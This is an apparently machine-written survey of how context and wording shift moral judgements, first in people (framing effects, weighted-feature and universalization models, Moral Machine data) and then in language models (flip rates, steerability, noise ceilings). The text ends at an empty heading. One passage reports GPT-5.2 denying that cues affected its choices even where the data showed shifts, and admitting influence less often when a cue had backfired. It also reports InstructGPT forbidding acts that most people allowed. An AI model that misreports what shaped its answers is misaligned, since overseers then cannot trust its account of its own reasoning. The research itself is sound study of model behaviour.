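The experiment with shipwrecked sailors is a problem for consistency reasoning, because judging the milder killing first made the harsher one seem less defensible. People trying to treat the cases alike should have moved their judgements closer together. Kumar and Campbell could reply that the participants noticed a relevant difference between drawing lots and picking a victim in secret. But then their account needs a way to tell in advance which pairs of cases people will regard as alike. Without one, it can explain a shift in either direction but can't predict which will occur.

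### Whether framing effects discredit moral intuitions

If wording and order can change a moral verdict, perhaps nobody should rely on such verdicts. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses this idea to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from others. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument as follows.

1. If people form intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
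2. An intuition is unreliable wherever a change of framing can alter it.
3. Framing can alter people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know that.
5. So in those situations people's moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Much hangs on this, because most people could not derive their everyday moral beliefs from anything else.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the opening premise for the sake of argument but denies that a framing effect is enough to make an intuition unreliable. People are justified in believing what they see, even though eyesight sometimes errs. Reliability depends on how likely it is that the frame decided the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong himself gives a 45% chance of error as an example of too much. In the experiment about lying to a friend, the two orders gave 88% and 66%, from which Demaree-Cotton concludes that a randomly chosen participant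 had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order.

As the previous section explained, at least 22% of people would switch, and these results allow up to 46%. If people meet both orders equally often, the chance of error due to order is half that share, because a person whose answer depends on the order is right in one order and wrong in the other. Order alone therefore produces errors in 11% to 23% of judgements, well below 45%. For the disease problem, where between 50% and 94% of people would switch, the same calculation gives 25% to 47%. Demaree-Cotton's reply therefore works against a general distrust of moral intuitions, but it is less secure for the problems most sensitive to wording.

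Later work has given Sinnott-Armstrong some support. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot show how much framing affects individuals. They tested the same people under both versions of four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgements. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when it doesn't change the intuition's content, which is a problem for philosophers who let strong intuitions override weak ones.

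Some psychologists doubt that people always have a settled judgement before they are asked for one. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can reverse completely from one task to another, and concludes that people sometimes construct them on the spot. But Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a situation matter morally. These findings could both be true if people have a fairly stable list of reasons but give each reason more or less weight depending on how they are asked.

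Particularists think that the force of a reason should often vary with the situation. In an example from Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole the book from the library. On this view, someone who weighs the same fact differently in two situations need not be inconsistent. A particularist can therefore defend a father who would kill for his own family and not for strangers, but cannot defend someone who changes sides on a trolley problem when "kill" replaces "save", because only the wording has changed.

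### Writing the reasons as weights

Any theory of moral judgement has to explain how people trade outcomes off against rules, as *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) argues. A weighted-feature model does this with numbers. A feature f describes something about the vignette, such as whether the act kills someone. A weight w states how much that feature counts for or against the act. The model adds up the products and converts the total into a probability of approval:

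z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The constant b represents a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The formula for p is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The total z is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of approving to the probability of disapproving, so z = 0 means a 50% probability of approving.

The next table applies this to the hostage dilemma. **The weights are invented for illustration**, with b set to 0.

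| Version | Killing the leader | Saving the hostages | Extra feature | Log-odds | Chooses the killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −2.0 | +1.6 | none | −0.4 | 40% |
| Further deaths prevented | −2.0 | +1.6 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Terrified screams | −2.0 | +2.0 | none | 0.0 | 50% |
| Your own family | −2.0 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 52% |

Context can add a feature or change the weight on an existing one. The clause about future crimes adds a feature and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The screams add hardly any new facts, so here they raise the weight on saving the hostages from 1.6 to 2.0. Each change shifts the judgement by 10 points, so an experiment with only these versions could not show whether context had added a feature or changed a weight.

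Changing the number of hostages could show whether a detail adds a separate reason or strengthens an existing one, because the two would then have different effects. Suppose the gang holds twice as many hostages and saving them counts double. The neutral version then gives 77%. The clause about future crimes still adds 0.4 to the log-odds, which raises the figure to 83%. The screams now add 0.8, because they increase the weight of every hostage, and raise it to 88%. The same distinction applies to the family tie, which the table treats as a bonus, although a larger weight on each life saved would fit Rai and Fiske's theory better.

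Because of the curve, the same weight can also produce shifts of different sizes. The family bonus of 0.5 raises the share who would break the rule from 40% to 52%, but in a dilemma where that share starts at 5%, it would rise only to 8%. A small shift in percentage points may therefore reflect a judgement that was already close to unanimous.

Pure framing effects expose a limit of the method. If the features record only facts, describing the same outcome with "saved" or "killed" gives the same features, and the model predicts no shift. To reproduce the human shift, a modeller has to enter the wording as a feature or let it change the weights. Modellers still can't tell from the formula whether the shift is a mistake, because the same arithmetic can describe a person swayed by a word and a person moved by a good reason.

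### Weights for groups and for individuals

The largest set of human answers for fitting such models comes from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes. The visitor chooses whether the car stays on course or swerves, which determines who dies. The scenarios use twenty kinds of character, including children, executives, criminals and cats. In some, pedestrians are crossing against the signal. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

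*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) attaches weights to abstract features instead of to characters. An old woman, for example, counts as "old" and "female". The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone who survives, and the probability of swerving is the logistic function of the value of swerving minus the value of staying.

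Each visitor has a personal set of weights. The model treats these as random draws around the average of the visitor's group, such as a country:

w(person) ~ Normal(w(group), Σ)

The matrix Σ describes how much people in the group differ in the weight they give each feature, and which weights tend to go together. People who give great weight to infants, for example, probably also give great weight to pregnant women, so an answer about infants helps the model estimate both weights.

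Kim and colleagues tested this on visitors who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They fitted the weights to the first eight answers and predicted the other five. The full model predicted better than one that used the same weights for everybody and one that estimated each person's weights separately. It also kept improving as more visitors were added, while the model that estimated people separately did not. This is useful for simulating individuals, because few participants judge enough vignettes to reveal all their weights.

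Response times gave an independent check, since the model had not used them. In 22,451 judgements by visitors from the United States, people tended to take longer when the model gave a probability of swerving close to 50%, which suggests that they found it harder to decide when the weighted reasons on each side were nearly equal.

### Finding a missing feature

A modeller can only give weights to features that somebody has thought of. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for overlooked features. They used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and compared several models on decisions not used to fit them.

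| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rules only: penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Weights for the characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and rules | 75.6% |
| Characters, rules and features found later | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always choosing the observed majority answer | 80.4% |

The neural network had more than 3,000 parameters and no theory of morality, while the model with characters and rules had 22 parameters. Where the two disagreed, the network had probably learned a pattern that the simpler model lacked.

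Agrawal and colleagues did not rely on comparing the simple model directly with the human data, because its largest errors there were misleading. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people were recorded as choosing to kill four humans to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% made that choice. With 649 answers, such a large gap is very unlikely to be chance, so the 99% figure looks like a fault in the data. The network predicted 17% for that dilemma, in line with the others.

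Comparison with the network revealed a genuine error in the simple model. When the choice was between a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, the model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing outweighed the greater value it gave the person. In one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of participants would let the person die, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals. The improved model then overestimated how often people would protect criminals. A separate experiment confirmed that people protect criminals less. When the alternative was to save a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

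They also found that visitors excused a child who crossed illegally, but were less forgiving when an adult crossed with the child. In a follow-up experiment, three of the four differences this pattern predicts were statistically significant. One explanation is that people hold the adult responsible for breaking a traffic rule, but not the child.

These findings look much like Dancy's claim about reasons. Being human normally counts heavily in favour of saving someone over an animal, but it counts for less if the human is a criminal. A modeller can add a feature for that combination, but a particularist would expect the modeller to have to keep adding features indefinitely. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. The Moral Machine data allow more than 11,000 combinations of three features, and real situations have no fixed list of characters.

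All the new features together raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, from 75.6% to 76.8%. A model can therefore seem nearly complete on average and still predict the wrong majority in a recognisable kind of case. Overall accuracy may barely change when a model captures contextual shifts, so anyone who wants to reproduce those shifts should check them directly.

### Hypothetical harm and exceptions to rules

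Some reasons for a moral judgement concern things that will never happen. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told people about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. If fewer than three of them use a powerful new hook, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. His plan was acceptable to 76% of participants when none of the others wanted the hook, but to 44% when all of them wanted it and had chosen not to use it.

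John's action has the same consequences in both versions, so a model that counts only actual harm predicts no difference. Levine and colleagues propose that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is the total welfare if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is the total welfare if everyone interested uses it. τ sets how strongly the difference between them counts, and β sets a general leaning towards disapproval. This is a weighted-feature model whose only feature is a hypothetical loss. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups this reasoning with other theories in which people judge an act by what everyone concerned could agree to.

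The participants might instead have inferred that using the hook was against local custom, since the others weren't using it. To test this, Levine and colleagues described a lake where the others still didn't use the hook, but any number of people could have done so without harming the fish. In this version, 93% found John's plan acceptable, compared with 51% when the fish were at risk, a difference that custom alone would not explain.

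Most individuals' judgements did not shift. In an experiment where each participant judged John's plan with several numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted it and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answer, mostly at the point where there were enough interested people to destroy the fish. A simulation that gave every participant the average weight could therefore match the group's curve but hardly any individual's judgements.

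Exceptions to rules are a richer test because several reasons apply at once. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, assembled 148 vignettes about jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property and breaking a summer camp's rule against "cannonball" jumps into the pool. The vignettes vary whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule, who benefits and who suffers. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar jump the queue, and 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours do so. Only 3% thought it acceptable for a man to take $100 from a stranger to break all his neighbour's windows, but 87% thought it acceptable for him to paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill the man's son.

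Jin and colleagues then asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, for the same judgements. It followed the rules too closely, and in 98.5% of its errors it forbade something that most people allowed. First asking it about the rule's purpose and the gains and losses cut that share to 67%, but raised accuracy only from 64% to 66%. These scores are dated, but the model's main weakness is still informative. It did worst on questions about a rule's purpose, and exceptions often depend on that purpose.

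### Language models as readers of features

An explicit model needs numbers as input, so somebody has to translate each vignette into numbers, which is slow and limits the model to prepared cases. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to do this. For the stories about Hank, GPT-4 estimated the cost of repairing the damage and reported how much the stranger was offering. A short formula then compared the two amounts and predicted how many people would approve. In another variant, GPT-4 also chose the features, and a regression (a statistical procedure that finds the best-fitting weights) learned their weights from human answers.

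| Method, on Jin and colleagues' vignettes | Majority predicted correctly | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges directly | 84% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 chooses and reads the features, regression judges | 83% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 reads features from psychology, explicit model judges | 84% | 11 points |
| People read the features, explicit model judges | 88% | 8 points |

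When GPT-4 judged the vignettes directly, it named the majority answer about as well as the combined methods did. It was much worse at predicting the size of the majority, and contextual shifts are changes in that size. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the regression had learned from human answers to these vignettes, while GPT-4 judging alone had not been given them. Some of the improvement may come from the human data rather than from splitting reading and judging into separate steps.

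The fishing story shows this more clearly. When GPT-4 judged alone, it predicted the majority judgement correctly in half the cases, with an average error of 44 points. When it supplied the estimates for Levine and colleagues' formula, it predicted every majority correctly and the average error fell to 13 points. The formula's average error was 6 points when people supplied the estimates.

People's estimates led to better predictions than GPT-4's, partly because people misjudged the situation. GPT-4 calculated the fishing community's welfare as the story specified, but people thought welfare would start to fall before the number of hooks reached the dangerous level. They also tended to overestimate the cost of repairing property. Kwon and colleagues point out that GPT-4's accuracy made the final prediction worse, because the formula describes how people judge the situation as they see it.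 A feature reader for simulated participants should therefore reproduce common misperceptions.

Wording makes this harder because a perfect reader would extract the same facts from "saved" and "killed", and the framing effect would disappear. A reader sensitive to wording might extract different facts, but perhaps in a way no human would. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes work by Albrecht and colleagues in which simple rewording reversed language models' moral verdicts without changing the moral content. It is safer to record the wording as a separate feature and estimate its weight from experiments with people.

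In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used people's answers to decide which contexts to distinguish. They asked 101 people to judge acts such as stealing and euthanasia in 300 short scenarios by choosing blame, support or neutral. Their program grouped the scenarios for each act by how similar the answers were. A language model then listed features that set each group apart, and the program learned weights for these features to assign new scenarios to a group. For euthanasia, explicit consent from the patient made the program more likely to assign a scenario to a group in which people mostly supported the act.

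This method predicted the most common human answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged directly. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because guessing among three answers would succeed about a third of the time, and one of the directly prompted models scored between 41% and 64% depending on the prompt. Each scenario also had only about 17 human judges, so the most common answer was sometimes uncertain.

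One of their examples shows why a visible list of features is useful. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The program recorded the feature "armed attacker" as present, although the scenario mentions no weapon except the farmer's. It still assigned the case to the right group, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the error. Anyone reading the features can spot the error, correct it and recalculate the result. When a language model gives only a verdict, there is no such list to correct, and an explanation in words may not match how the model reached the verdict.

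A visible list of features does not help when a relevant feature is missing from it. Suppose the gang's leader in a new version of the hostage dilemma is a boy of fifteen. The model in the invented example has no weight for age, so it still predicts 40%, however much his age matters to people. A language model asked only about the listed features would not mention his age. Researchers can also ask it for anything else that might matter, and Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4's own suggestions overlapped considerably with the features that psychologists had chosen. But even once they know to consider age, researchers need answers from people who have read the new version to learn how much it changes the judgement.

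## How to measure a shift in a language model's judgement

To measure how context shifts a language model's judgement, researchers compare its answers to matched pairs of prompts that differ only in context. The model's answers may also depend on the letter beside an option or the position of the instructions, so researchers repeat the comparison with several forms of the question.

### From 60 answers to one shift

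Sauter and Schirmer collected the 60 replies for each version by using three question formats, presenting the answers in both orders, and repeating each combination ten times. Depending on the format, the model had to give the letter A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or say whether it preferred one action to the other. Sauter and Schirmer sorted the replies into rule-breaking choices, rule-keeping choices, refusals to answer and unusable text. They classified most replies with simple matching rules and the rest with another language model.

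Suppose a model judges the neutral and family versions of the hostage dilemma. The invented counts below show how often it chooses the killing, out of ten replies in each cell.

| Question format | Place of the killing | Neutral version | Family version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | First | 3 | 5 |
| Letter A or B | Second | 9 | 10 |
| Repeat the action | First | 3 | 4 |
| Repeat the action | Second | 3 | 5 |
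| Yes or no | First | 4 | 5 |
| Yes or no | Second | 2 | 4 |

In the neutral version, the model chooses the killing in 12 of 20 replies (60%) when it has to give a letter, and in 6 of 20 (30%) in each of the other formats. The marginal action likelihood, m, is the average of these shares:

m(x) = [p₁(a\* | x) + p₂(a\* | x) + p₃(a\* | x)] / 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of rule-breaking answers in the three formats. The neutral version gives (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.40, and the family version gives (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.55. With m in place of a single share, the contextual shift is

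shift = m(v(x)) − m(x) = 0.55 − 0.40 = +15 percentage points

The shift measured on a single dilemma has a standard error of between eight and nine points, so it is weak evidence on its own. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over 138 to 269 dilemmas, depending on the kind of change, and used a bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. They drew dilemmas at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average shift. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

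An average shift does not reveal whether any decision changed. For that, researchers use the flip rate:

flip rate = (vignettes where m(x) and m(v(x)) lie on opposite sides of 0.5) / (all vignettes)

The hostage dilemma counts as a flip because m rises from 0.40 to 0.55. A dilemma that moved from 0.05 to 0.20 would have the same shift but no flip. A high flip rate may therefore mean only that many of the model's answers were close to an even split to begin with. The boundary mass measures how common that is:

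boundary mass = (vignettes where |m(x) − 0.5| ≤ δ) / (all vignettes)

With δ = 0.1, the hostage dilemma falls just within the boundary. The average of m cannot replace this measure, because an average of 0.5 could come from 100 dilemmas in which the model breaks the rule half the time, or from 50 in which it always does and 50 in which it never does.

A study needs a rule for handling refusals. When a model gave no valid answers in one format, Sauter and Schirmer set its share for that format to 0.5. If the model in the example declined all 20 yes-or-no questions about the neutral version, its share for that format would be 50% instead of 30%, m(x) would rise to 0.47, and the shift would fall from 15 points to 8. Most of the 22 models gave refusals or unusable text less than 5% of the time, but Llama 2 7B did so much more often. Discarding refusals can also distort the shift if the change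 of context affects how often the model refuses, so a study should report the refusal rate for each version.

### Why one question format is not enough

In the invented table, the model looks willing to kill when it has to answer with a letter and unwilling in the other two formats. The order of the answers matters even more. A careless researcher who asked only for a letter, and listed the killing first in the neutral version but second in the family version, would report a rise from 30% to 100%.

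A related mistake affected the first large Moral Machine test of language models. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models up to 50,000 scenarios about self-driving cars, each presented as a choice between "Case 1" and "Case 2". For each attribute, such as age, he calculated how much more likely a model was to spare characters at one end of the scale than at the other, averaging over everything else in the scenario. Most models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Llama 2 7B also appeared to favour people of high status, and to slightly favour men and people who were breaking the law.

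Oh and Demberg reversed these preferences by relabelling the cases. The reversal occurred partly because Takemoto's program had distributed the attributes unevenly between the cases. Choosing Case 1 favoured old people in about three-quarters of the scenarios that varied age, and men in about the same share of those that varied gender. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer old people and men, whatever the text said about them. Under the new labels, Llama 2 tended to answer "(B)", which corresponded to the old Case 2, so the apparent preferences reversed.

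Oh and Demberg then generated scenarios with an even distribution. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of them, and most of its measured preferences were close to zero.

The uneven scenarios may also explain why GPT-4, unlike human participants, oddly seemed to have a slight preference for saving obese people over fit ones. In the balanced scenarios, GPT-4 chose Case 2 59% of the time and Case 1 33% of the time. Choosing Case 2 saved the less fit people in about three-quarters of Takemoto's relevant scenarios, so the same leaning towards Case 2 would by itself create an apparent preference for them of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 10 in Takemoto's results.

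*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, using the same prompts and method of generating scenarios. GPT-4 models were over 90 points more likely to spare humans than pets, compared with about 60 points for people. A habit of choosing one label cannot explain so large a gap, because always choosing the same case would produce a gap of only about 50 points, even if the new scenarios were as uneven as the old ones. Gaps of 10 points, however, need a balanced test before anyone interprets them.

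A model's answers can vary with the wording and format of the prompt even when the scenarios are balanced. Oh and Demberg presented the same dilemmas in 16 forms, varying the labels, order, separators and phrasing of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 forms in 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three each scored below 2%. This criterion is strict, since a model that departed at random from its usual answer on only 13% of the other prompts would also score about 12%.

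A breakdown by attribute is more informative. Oh and Demberg compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to two altered prompts, one for each pair of labels. In dilemmas between humans and pets, Llama 3.1 70B's three answers differed in 16% of cases on average. In dilemmas about gender, they differed in 70% of cases, compared with the 75% expected from random answers. So the model's preference for humans is fairly robust, but its choices between men and women depend mostly on the prompt.

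Presenting the options in both orders removes a model's preference for a label from the measured shift. A model that always answers "B" never chooses the killing when it is listed first and always chooses it when it is listed second. Its m is therefore 50% for both versions, and the shift is zero. But a model whose answers divide evenly in each order would also have an m of 50%, so researchers should publish the figures for each order as well.

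### Rewriting real dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. These posts leave more room for differences in storytelling than short invented dilemmas do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. Four other models then judged the originals and rewrites, blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or giving no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a flip whenever a model's verdict on a rewrite differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

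| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit: a sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| Persuasion: a sentence for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| Retold in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Retold in the third person, without the forum's vocabulary | 27.3% |

A model may also change its verdict when nothing in the post has changed. The three runs on the original post gave different verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, with an average of 8.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than this noise. But their measure overstates the noise, because it counts a case as a disagreement if just one of the three runs differs. A single new run would differ from the majority less often, probably in 3% to 5% of cases. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect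 beyond the noise. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, had a flip rate of 7.3% under surface edits, though its three runs differed in only 3.9% of cases.

The retellings changed the models' verdicts, but point of view may not be the main reason. The first-person retelling keeps the narrator as "I" and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Both retellings also removed the forum's vocabulary, and the models received instructions adapted to each form. Switching from first to third person added only six percentage points to the effect of these other changes.

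Flip rates also don't measure the direction of a change, which matters most for the persuasion cues. A sentence reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. The self-defence sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" was meant to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally found nobody at fault, but when the self-defence sentence replaced the narrator's closing question, three of the four blamed the narrator.

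Changing the question so that the model had to explain itself before judging flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that sets a model's general behaviour, flipped 22.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured them on 100 unaltered posts, selected so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and that was the most stable verdict. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of posts on which verdicts change easily, so these rates may overstate the question's influence relative to the story's.

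Posts on which a model's verdict varied from run to run were about twice as likely to flip after a rewrite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the variation in 14 runs and used a separate run as the baseline for counting flips. If they had used the same runs for both, one verdict that differed by chance could have made a post look variable and also produced a flip.

### Pushing in both directions

Testing a single cue can show how far a model's judgement moves, but not whether the opposite cue would move it equally far. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) runs each comparison without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the matching cue towards option B. It tests five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

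The three benchmarks used to measure a shift in the model's judgement are a triage task, BBQ and DailyDilemmas. In the triage task, the model decides which of two groups to save from death. Each group contains one to ten people, and the groups differ in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. BBQ tests for social bias. For example, one question asks whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, although the text does not say. DailyDilemmas presents everyday choices, such as whether to play an important match while injured.

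Six of the seven cues were single sentences. One was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by the name of a group. Others cited a survey, a rumour, the user's happiness or what a helpful assistant would do, and one described the model as a member of the group. The seventh was a set of three worked examples that all favoured the same group. In DailyDilemmas, the cues named a value, such as courage, instead of a group.

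| Result | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift with a cue | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average difference between two runs without a cue | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Apparently neutral cases with an unequal response to the two cues | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant shifts away from the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The average shift counts movement in either direction as positive, so it would be above zero even if the cues had no effect. The second row shows how large it would be in that case. The measured shifts are 5 to 14 times that size, although Blandfort and colleagues repeated the runs on triage and BBQ only for models without reasoning. In an extreme case on BBQ, adding one sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would do changed how often DeepSeek chose the old person from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending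 on which group the sentence named.

To compare the two directions, Blandfort and colleagues calculated steerability, the change in log-odds that a cue produces towards its own target:

steerability towards d = ln(odds of choosing d with the cue) − ln(odds of choosing d without it)

Suppose a model saves the young in 60% of comparisons without a cue, in 80% with a cue towards the young and in 55% with a cue towards the old. Its steerability towards the young is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98. Its steerability towards the old is ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.20. The asymmetry is the difference between the two, 0.78 in favour of the young.

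A case counted as neutral if the choice rate without a cue was not detectably different from 50%. In about 40% of the neutral cases on triage and BBQ, the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other, although it would have looked impartial in a test without cues. The triage result is firmer because it rests on 135 neutral cases and remains at 43.0% after a correction for the number of tests. BBQ had only 28 neutral cases, and the same correction lowers its figure to 28.6%. The DailyDilemmas figure, 8.8%, is not far above the 5% expected by chance.

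Some cues backfired, shifting the model's choices away from the preference they expressed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 saved the old in 42% of triage comparisons. This fell to 11% when the user expressed a preference for the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user expressed a preference for the old. The backfire persisted through ten rewordings of the cue. On triage and BBQ, about three-quarters of the significant shifts in GPT-5.2 without reasoning went against the cue, but cues hardly ever backfired on DeepSeek. The averages in the table are therefore a poor guide to any particular model. The written reasoning of several models suggests one cause. They often objected to a cue as discriminatory and then overcorrected, for example by saving nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans.

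Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, after each choice, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. When the cue had significantly backfired, the models identified it but denied that it had affected their choice in 78% of replies. Nearly all of these replies came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had only 100 such trials and admitted an effect in 92 of them.

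Many of the denials may be true, although Blandfort and colleagues treat them as inconsistent with the data. If a cue moves a choice rate from 40% to 60%, it may have changed as few as one choice in five, and nobody can tell which ones. In one reply, GPT-5.2 said it had chosen a group because it contained three people and the other only two. It might well have made the same choice without the cue. However, GPT-5.2's admissions did depend on the direction of the shift. On BBQ, it admitted an effect in 79% of trials where the cue had worked as intended and in 25% of those where it had backfired. Asking a model whether the context influenced it is therefore no substitute for a matched pair.

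On triage, reasoning before the answer reduced the effect of the cues based on user preference, emotion and role-play by 65% on average. But on both triage and BBQ, it more than tripled the effect of the biased examples, apparently because models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule.

Refusals also depended on the cue. After examples that favoured the rich, Qwen3 with reasoning gave no valid answer to 61% of the triage questions about wealth, compared with 15% after examples that favoured the poor. Blandfort and colleagues discarded invalid answers, so the two percentages they compared for this model came from different mixes of questions.

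Adding text to a prompt can shift a model's answer even when the text is irrelevant. To check for this, Blandfort and colleagues replaced some cues with irrelevant sentences of similar form, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. In most models the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant sentences, but Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning responded strongly to both. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their experiment did not include such a comparison. Their emotional versions averaged 49 words and their neutral versions 36, so part of the shift they measured might come from length. A third version of the hostage dilemma, with an unemotional clause as long as the one about screams, would show how much of the shift is due to length.

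### Percentage points and log-odds

Even a well-measured shift can mislead researchers when they compare it with the human shift. People and models often start from different shares, and the same change in log-odds moves a share near 50% further than one near 0%. Suppose a family tie adds 0.5 to the log-odds of killing the gang's leader for both people and a model. If people start at 57%, they rise by 12 percentage points, to about 69%, while a model that starts at 10% rises by only 5, to about 15%.

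Equal shifts in percentage points can likewise reflect unequal weights. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds, but a rise from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. Sauter and Schirmer found that the size of a model's shift in percentage points did not depend on how often it broke the rule in the neutral versions. In log-odds, the same pattern would suggest that context has more weight in the models that rarely break the rule.

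The best scale depends on the purpose. Predicting a survey result requires percentage points, because they show how many answers will change. Log-odds are better for comparing the weight of a reason, but they become unstable near 0% and 100%. With 0 killings in 60 replies, the log-odds are minus infinity, so Blandfort and colleagues add one half to each count. Going from 0 to 3 killings in 60 replies is then a shift of 2.0 in log-odds, four times the effect of the family tie in the example, although it comes from only three replies. Publishing the raw counts lets readers check for such cases.

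### Noise in the human data

Researchers often ask whether a model shifts most on the vignettes where people shift most, and answer with a correlation between the two sets of shifts. Random error in either set lowers that correlation, as the attenuation formula shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_people × R_model)

R is the reliability of the measured shifts, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between vignettes:

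R = (variance of true shifts) / (variance of true shifts + variance of sampling error)

Measured human shifts can be noisy. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, each of 132 people judged one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. When judgements are split almost evenly, the standard error of a shift is √(0.25/33 + 0.25/33), or about 12 percentage points. If the true shifts vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 points, R_people is about 0.40. The noise ceiling is then √0.40 = 0.63, which is the expected correlation even for a model that reproduced every true human shift and was measured without error.

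Noise in the model's answers lowers the expected correlation further. With 60 replies per version, R_model is about 0.55 on the same assumptions, and the expected correlation for a perfect model falls to 0.47. An observed correlation of 0.35 is therefore about three-quarters of what a perfect model would be expected to achieve with these data. Extra model replies are cheap, but better human data require more participants. With 200 people per version, R_people would be 0.80 and the ceiling would be 0.89.

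In practice nobody knows how much the true shifts vary. Researchers can instead divide the participants at random into two halves, calculate the shifts in each half and correlate them. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the full sample is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

so a correlation of 0.25 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.40.

With only 20 vignettes, the correlation between two unrelated sets of shifts has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance alone will often produce values of 0.3 in either direction. Correcting for noise does not solve this problem, because dividing a correlation by 0.47 also roughly doubles its standard error.

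## Whether existing language models shift as people do

A language model can fail to shift as people do by responding too little to an edit that changes a vignette's meaning, or too much to one that doesn't. Researchers have found both failures, sometimes in the same model. They have also found that some changes of context move models and people in the same direction, though seldom by the same amount or on the same vignettes.

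### Context that moves both models and people

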